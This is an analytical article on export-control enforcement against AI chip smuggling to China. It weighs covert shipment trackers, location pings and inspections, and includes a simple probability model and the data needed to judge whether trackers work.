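Smugglers may have learned to defeat the trackers. If they search every shipment, they will find many of the devices, and because the tactic relies on secrecy, it will become less useful as more people hear about it. The Reuters story probably contributed to this.

But a tracker can be useful even if someone finds it. The two resellers were in China, inspecting shipments that smugglers had already diverted. By then, a working tracker might have reported most of the route, including the warehouse where someone changed the labels. Removing it would hide the final address but not erase the earlier reports. The resellers also told Reuters only about their searches, not how often they missed a tracker.

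Trackers may instead be useful because smugglers have to worry about them. Searching for them is cheap. If a technician earning $50 an hour spent two hours on each server, the search would cost $100, or 0.025% of the price of a $400,000 machine. Delay and distrust do more harm to a smuggling operation. Someone who finds a tracker has to wonder whether investigators already know the route, and whether a supplier or freight company is helping them. A network might then abandon a warehouse or a front company that took months to set up.

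How much this fear deters people probably depends on where they live. The authorities arrested Yang, Liaw and Lui in the United States. A reseller in Shenzhen who never leaves China risks losing a supplier or a shipment but is unlikely to go to an American prison, and may treat searching for trackers as routine work.

The resellers' interviews show that at least two people knew about trackers and kept trading. They don't show how many others were deterred, because a reporter looking for chip resellers will not usually find the ones who quit. The evidence suggests that trackers worry some smugglers and make them take precautions, but have not stopped the trade. It is hard to claim a stronger effect, because $510 million worth of servers were allegedly diverted within about three weeks in 2025, a year after the Dell shipment in which sources described trackers.

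### An illustrative model

Simple arithmetic can show how often a smuggling network might run into a tracker. The numbers are invented, because the government has not published real ones. Suppose that 2% of shipments carry a tracker and that agents choose those shipments at random. A network that sends 20 shipments, about as many as prosecutors attributed to ALX Solutions, then meets at least one tracker with probability

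1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

The term 0.98 is the chance that a single shipment has no tracker, and raising it to the twentieth power gives the chance that none of the 20 has one. If smugglers find and remove half the trackers before they report anything useful, only 1% of shipments carry a working one. The chance of meeting a working tracker is then

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

| Shipments sent by the network | Meets at least one tracker | Meets at least one that works |
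|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |

On these numbers, a small smuggling network will probably avoid detection, while a large one will probably encounter a working tracker even if smugglers remove half of the trackers. This fits the goal Feldgoise described for export enforcement, which is to disrupt large smuggling rings rather than stop every chip.

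The weakest assumption is that agents choose shipments at random, since they reportedly choose suspicious ones. If they choose well enough that 10% of smuggled shipments carry a tracker, compared with 2% of all shipments, a network that smuggles 20 shipments has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) that at least one carries a tracker.

Targeting can also make the odds worse when agents have poor leads. Suppose there are ten smuggling networks of equal size and agents suspect only one. They put trackers on 20% of its shipments and on none of the others'. The average across the ten networks is still 2%, and the suspected network is almost certain to meet a tracker, but the other nine face no risk. A network picked at random therefore has only about a 10% chance of meeting a tracker.

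The model also assumes that smugglers are equally good at finding every tracker. In practice, one network may find nearly all of them and another may never look. The model leaves out everything that happens after a tracker reports, when agents still have to build a case from the signal. If only half of the working trackers led to charges, the 18% would fall to just under 10%. On the other hand, the model also leaves out smugglers whom the risk deters, and the possibility that one success could lead agents to records of a network's other shipments.

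### What each tool can reveal, and when

A covert tracker is most useful between the factory and the data centre. A built-in location check that relies on pings works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. Inspectors can examine goods at any stage, but only in one place at a time.

| Stage | Covert tracker | Pings | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road, at sea or in the air | Reports the route of a chosen shipment, with gaps | No information | Possible where officers stop the goods |
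| In a warehouse | May report the building | No information | Can count and test what is there |
| Running in a data centre | Until the battery dies or someone removes it | Can cover every participating chip repeatedly | Can count and test on the day of the visit |
| Use over the internet by a Chinese company | No information | No information | Little, unless inspectors can see customer records |

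Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that pings have a blind spot during shipping and storage. If a rule had required chips to answer their first ping within 60 days of delivery, all the servers in the Super Micro case that allegedly went to China in those three weeks of 2025 could have arrived before the first deadline passed. At a price of $400,000 per server, the shipments would have included roughly 1,300 servers with about 10,000 chips.

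Pings would have helped soon afterwards, once the deadline passed. Super Micro and BIS would have known that about 10,000 chips, all sold to the same customer, had never responded. They would not have known where the chips were, but they would have had a good reason to stop sales to Company-1 until it explained. The scheme allegedly ran through 2024 and 2025, so stopping later orders might have prevented much of the loss.

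A built-in check would mainly add leads that don't depend on earlier suspicion. It would also make failed checks easier to compare across buyers. If 5% of chips belonging to honest customers are normally offline, a buyer of 1,000 chips should have about 50 that don't respond. If 250 didn't respond, that buyer would stand out, even if the extra 200 were in a crate that no landmark server could reach.

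Built-in checks would probably come too late for the estimated 450,000 chips already smuggled. They would also depend on a law that Congress had not passed by early December 2026, or on sellers such as Nvidia continuing to require them.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost of evading location checks could deter some smuggling, but that the exact amount was "unknowable". The same uncertainty applies to covert trackers.

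### How inspections can fail

A visual inspection may not reveal that servers have been replaced with replicas. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the Super Micro defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas at Company-1's storage sites to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, while the real servers were already in China. Some of the replicas appeared at an audit in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

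Prosecutors described the second staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but did not disclose whether the Commerce inspectors were deceived. The attempt left evidence, because surveillance cameras recorded people preparing the replicas.

Inspection is harder when there are many servers. One of the prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed involved an inspection covering 2,107 servers. If reading each serial number took two minutes, one inspector would need about 70 hours to check them all. Testing a random sample is much faster. If a tenth of the servers were missing or fake, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling works only if the test can distinguish a real server from a replica. If the inspector checks only the labels and the replicas have convincing ones, a larger sample will not help.

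Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works, check the labels for tampering and verify the identity of everyone who meets them. They describe a case in which one defendant pretended to be an assistant from the facility's law firm.

BIS knows from licences and export filings how many chips a company has received over time, but most buyers do not have to report how many they hold now. An inspector who counts 900 chips may not know whether there should be 900 or 1,000. BIS already requires data centres it has approved in advance under a special programme to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and it could extend that duty to others.

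Built-in checks, inspections and trackers could also be used in sequence. Suppose a reseller in Malaysia receives 50 servers and, two months later, 20 have not responded to a ping. BIS could ask Malaysian officials for a joint inspection of all 50. If the 20 turned out to be replicas, agents would still not know where the real ones had gone, but they would have grounds to put a tracker in the reseller's next shipment. Used this way, trackers could be worth having even if they were rare and smugglers found many of them.

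### The data that would settle the dispute

BIS and its partner agencies probably hold most of the data needed to judge whether trackers catch smugglers. The basic figures are how many trackers agents have installed, how many were still reporting when the shipment reached its destination, and how many tracked shipments were diverted. It would also help to know how many trackers were found and removed, how many ended up with innocent buyers, and how many led to a seizure or a charge.

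Even a high success rate could be misleading if agents put trackers only on their most suspicious shipments. Many of those shipments would turn out to be smuggled, and the agents might have proved it without a tracker. A fair comparison needs similar shipments without trackers. For example, agents with 200 equally suspicious shipments could choose 100 at random for trackers and investigate the rest by other means. If they confirmed diversion in 30 of the tracked shipments and 10 of the others, most of the difference would be due to the trackers.

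Deterrence is harder to measure because it leaves no seized goods or court files. The price of smuggled chips in China is one possible clue. If trackers made smuggling riskier, resellers should charge more, and the gap between the smuggled and official prices should widen. But a new export rule, a chip shortage or Beijing's approval of more legal imports would also affect the price. To isolate the effect of trackers, researchers would need to know when agents began using them widely, or at least compare routes where smugglers expected trackers with routes where they did not.

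Publishing totals does not have to expose any current investigation. Customs gave Congress's auditors such a count for aircraft in the 1990s, and BIS could do the same for AI servers after the relevant cases close.
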